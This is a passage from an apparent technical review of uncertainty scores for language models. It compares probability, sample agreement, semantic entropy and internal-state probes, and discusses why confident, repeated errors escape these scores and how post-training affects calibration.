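A comparison of scores is fair only if they all rank the same answers, and Ou and colleagues' results suggest that theirs did not always do so. On GSM8K without reasoning, raw sequence probability and Qwen3-4B's stated confidence ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.59. But the error rate among the answers kept, averaged as a user keeps more and more of them, starting with those scored most trustworthy, was 94% for raw sequence probability and 69% for stated confidence.

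The two figures could not have come from the same set of answers, because if about 5% of the answers are right, even a perfect ranking gives an average error rate of about 80%. Asking for a confidence must have made the answers more accurate, perhaps because the longer prompt led the model to work through some of the steps. Stated confidence therefore appears strong on that task partly because the model did better at the mathematics.

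### Which rankings survive

Probability's advantage on multiple-choice questions is among the best-supported findings, because it appeared with both LM-Polygraph models and answers were scored by simple accuracy. The advantage of agreement after written reasoning seems about as well supported. It held on trivia and mathematics for all three models in the table, and it has a clear mechanism. However, Ou and colleagues used small models, so the gap may differ in size for the much stronger models now in use.

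For short free-form answers without reasoning, whether agreement or sequence probability works better depends on the model. LM-Polygraph found agreement slightly better, while Ou and colleagues found differences in AUROC ranging from 0.23 in favour of agreement to 0.09 in favour of raw sequence probability. Before deploying either kind of score on direct answers, it is worth testing both on the model in question, which takes a few hundred labelled examples.

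The evidence that comparing meanings works better than comparing words is mixed. Semantic entropy did not beat lexical agreement in any of LM-Polygraph's length groups, and within single tasks it was clearly ahead only on summaries judged against a reference. The degree-matrix score gained 0.02 to 0.03 on CoQA and TriviaQA, lost 0.14 on mathematics, and was ahead on translation only under the measure that resembles it. ROUGE-L takes almost no computation, so it is a reasonable default unless the answers vary a lot in wording.

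The ranking on summaries is not robust, because it reverses with the choice of reference. CoCoA's advantage over its own probability component looks robust, but the evidence comes from one research group and from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered without the long reasoning now common. After such reasoning, the probability factor may carry little information, and multiplying it by agreement might then do no better than agreement alone.

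## Wrong answers that are probable and repeated

Probability and agreement can fail on the same answer because both come from the same model. If the model has learned a falsehood thoroughly, the false answer is probable and recurs across samples. Such scores are usually used because, as Kang and colleagues describe, models are more likely to invent answers when their confidence is low. Several recent studies have instead looked for errors made with high confidence.

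Suppose a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 0.95. Ten samples will all repeat it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and 100 samples will contain it about 95 times. Drawing more samples estimates the probability more precisely but doesn't show whether the answer is right, since a right answer with the same probability would be repeated as often. Dropout might reveal some of these errors if the masked networks disagreed, but researchers have mostly studied such errors with token sampling.

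### Errors that every sample repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the greedy one. It calls all other wrong answers inconsistent errors. The paper uses trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ.

They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes the definition looser than it sounds. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.82 and one other answer has the remaining 0.18, sampling at this temperature raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.95, and all 15 samples then agree on it about half the time. Some self-consistent errors may therefore be somewhat doubtful by the model's own probabilities.

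For each model, Tan and colleagues made one test set of correct answers and self-consistent errors, and another of correct answers and inconsistent errors. The table averages the AUROC over both datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal state.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
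|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. The samples for each such error all agree, so entropy calculated from the sample counts would be zero, and no right answer could look more certain. The drop in sentence probability's performance is more informative, because Tan and colleagues did not select the errors by their probability. Its score of 0.56 is close to guessing, so sentence probability would do little to catch the errors that agreement misses.

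#### Larger models

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors, which therefore made up a larger share of the total. This fits Ou and colleagues' finding that larger models had lower uncertainty under all the methods they compared. A larger model may repeat the same wrong answer to a question that a small model answers wrongly in several different ways.

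Faulty reference answers could also produce this trend. If a reference is wrong, the test counts a good model's consistently right answer as a self-consistent error. The number of such cases would not fall as models improved. Tan and colleagues found only one disagreement with a human annotator in 300 correctness labels, but it is unclear whether the annotator checked the reference answers. The trend also covers only two model families, so it is weak evidence about the much larger models now in use.

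### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model can make a confident error even on a question it is able to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in a greedy run and in five samples, then put them in two longer prompts. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, says that Alice is smarter, and has the model answer as Bob, who only needs to pass the test.

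The tests covered base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An answer counted as certain if its score passed the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers passed. These thresholds were not always strict. For the base version of Mistral 7B with the child prompt, the threshold was a first-token probability of 0.5, and about 20% of wrong answers exceeded it. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% of wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9. Wrong answers from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model were about as certain as those from the 9-billion version, or slightly more so.

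The Alice and Bob prompt is weaker evidence than the child prompt, because a model playing the less able student might be expected to make mistakes, while the child prompt gives no such reason to expect them. The errors also overlapped between prompts more than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the two prompts' sets of high-probability errors overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of wrong answers.

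Sampling the same prompt repeatedly would miss many of these errors, but asking the plain question would expose them. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that differences between paraphrases accounted for more of the variation in the chat model's answers. This suggests that rewording matters more after a model is turned into a chatbot.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and varied the wording, instructions and sampling settings. For 62% of the questions the models had got wrong, at least one variation produced the right answer. For 36%, every answer was wrong and none expressed doubt. Kim and colleagues call these errors confabulations. A confabulation is not necessarily a self-consistent error,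 because the model may give a different wrong answer each time, and low agreement between the answers could then flag it.

Consistency across prompts does not prove correctness either. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models applying concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after accounting for benchmark performance.

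### What post-training does to the scores

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers, preference optimisation makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well. The 2023 GPT-4 technical report is an early source for the finding that post-training harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites it to show that calibration can get worse even when accuracy improves.

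Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why base models tend to be well calibrated. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3 on a type of question where A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40%. Its average training loss is 0.696, and lowering A's probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training on text therefore pushes the model towards calibration, provided it can predict which answer it is likely to give before it starts writing.

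If the reward is instead 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the probability that the model answers A, the expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. The model would then always answer A and be wrong 40% of the time, and neither probability nor agreement could be used to detect the errors.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 experiments. They sampled 50 answers for each question and used the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly, including small ones, were nearly always well calibrated. Post-trained models were often overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the one trained with preference optimisation was much worse calibrated than the base model or the one with only supervised fine-tuning.

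*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning also causes overconfidence, at least on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. The two results may be compatible, because the theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data, and fine-tuning data may be very unlike MMLU.

#### How many confident answers are wrong

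In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed one version of Llama 3.1 8B through its post-training. They asked it 22,267 factual questions at each stage and counted answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
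| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After preference optimisation | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors became nearly 14 times as common, but most of the new confident answers were right. The last column matters more to someone who accepts every answer above 0.95, because it shows the error rate among those answers. That rate roughly tripled, from about what good calibration would allow to well above it.

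The paper's counts differ between tables. Post-trained Qwen3-8B has 1,768 confident errors in one and 924 in another, so all these figures are approximate. Every version of the counts still shows a large increase, and two annotators confirmed 493 of 500 sampled errors as genuine. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but without it, post-trained models still made about 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as base models.

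Huang and colleagues also drew ten samples for each confident error, and 68% of the errors appeared in all ten. Their sampling settings made this likely. They kept only the most probable tokens needed to reach 90% of the total probability, so a token with a probability of 0.95 was always chosen. They report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones, and the same settings may have contributed.

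*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured the change in sampling more directly, by asking models to draw answers from a stated distribution. For OLMo-2, the distance between the requested and actual distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over the same three stages of post-training. Agreement between samples can therefore reflect post-training as well as what the model learned from text.

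### Repeated errors after written reasoning

Agreement did well in benchmarks when models reasoned before answering, but reasoning also makes wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can run with or without reasoning on the same weights. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random would match. For example, if three of four wrong answers are 36 and the other is 40, three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.5.

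Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. It also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, so the increase is not only because reasoning leaves harder problems unsolved. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) suggests that this happens because a model that commits to a wrong approach early in its reasoning tends to reach the same wrong answer in each run.

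Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of eight samples were right, from 37% to 14%. Agreement still ranked answers well overall, with an AUROC of 0.92 on MATH-500 for the smaller model with reasoning on and 0.95 with it off. On the other benchmarks, the figures were 0.81 and 0.87. These results suggest that the 0.51 Huang and colleagues reported is not typical of post-trained models.

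Althoubi's results also seem to conflict with the tests by Ou and colleagues, in which reasoning greatly improved agreement on mathematics. This may be because Ou's models solved very few problems without reasoning, while Althoubi's non-reasoning models solved at least 84% of MATH-500 and so probably wrote out some working anyway.

Results on hard questions can be much worse than the average. Althoubi cites an audit by Kaihua Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on graduate-level science questions even when more than 80% of its samples agreed. The exact model versions were not recorded, so the figure is rough. Part of the agreement came from the position of the multiple-choice options, and shuffling them lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29. Shuffling is therefore an easy extra test for multiple-choice questions.

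### What can catch these errors

A second model helps because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The overlap may be larger between models with similar training data, as it seemed to be for the M2M translation systems.

Tan and colleagues had the second model read the answer instead of writing its own, and trained a probe on the second model's internal state. This takes one pass through the second model, plus labelled answers for training. On self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B in SciQ, a probe of Qwen's own internal state had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe of a Llama model raised this to 0.845 with the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.879 with the 70-billion-parameter one. But the 70-billion model's probe reached 0.874 on its own, so most of that gain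 may come from using a stronger model. Someone who can run the stronger model might do better to use it to answer the question.

A probe of the model's internal state takes almost no extra computation, but it requires white-box access and labelled answers. When Tan and colleagues trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, its average AUROC on self-consistent errors fell from 0.81 to 0.75. Kim and colleagues found that internal signals were the best uncertainty signals for detecting confabulations. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a small Qwen model's samples agreed on a wrong answer to a mathematics question, although its internal state was close to a pattern associated with uncertainty.

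Huang and colleagues, however, converted each layer's internal state into token probabilities and found that confident right and wrong answers developed in nearly the same way. This is compatible with the probe results, because a trained probe can use patterns that have little effect on the next token.

**Checking against sources** can supply facts that the model lacks, but it requires a search for each answer and only works if the search finds the right fact. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, methods that added outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations they flagged, while other methods corrected almost none. These figures measure correction, and a person comparing the answers with a good source might detect many more errors. Leaving that comparison to the original model may be unwise, since *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors held with high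 confidence tend to persist even when the model is given evidence against them.

Inviting the model to admit doubt gives mixed results. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell from 36% of errors to 4%. When Huang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a similar instruction, it removed only 5.6% of confident errors and lost about a third of the right answers. The results probably differ because Kim and colleagues reclassified an error if the model expressed doubt under any of many variations, whereas Huang and colleagues used one prompt. Getting the larger benefit would therefore mean running the question many times.

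Developers could also change the training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes rewarding right answers for agreeing with the other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. Huang and colleagues limited how far preference optimisation could widen the gap in probability between answers. Compared with ordinary preference optimisation, this cut confident errors by 35% after eight passes through the data, but by only 2% after one.

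### Sorting answers when some errors give no warning

Confident errors may be a minority, and if so, the scores are still useful for deciding what to check first. In the five post-trained models that Huang and colleagues compared, answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 made up roughly 5% to 16% of errors. Simhi and colleagues found a share of up to 40%, but with looser thresholds and only on questions that the models could answer.

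In the results from Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on inconsistent ones. AUROC is an average over the bad outputs, so the overall figure would be 0.80 if 20% of errors were self-consistent (0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.88) and 0.67 if half were. Semantic entropy could therefore get worse at detecting errors as models improve, if the inconsistent errors disappear first.

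Suppose 1,000 answers include 160 inconsistent errors and 40 self-consistent ones. Even if low agreement flagged every inconsistent error and no right answers, 40 of the remaining 840 answers would be wrong. The error rate would fall from 20% to 4.8%, which may still be too high for anyone who acts on unflagged answers without checking them. If a second model repeated 9.6% of those 40 errors, comparing the two models' answers would miss only about four. But the comparison would also flag right answers whenever the second model was wrong, and someone would have to check those too.
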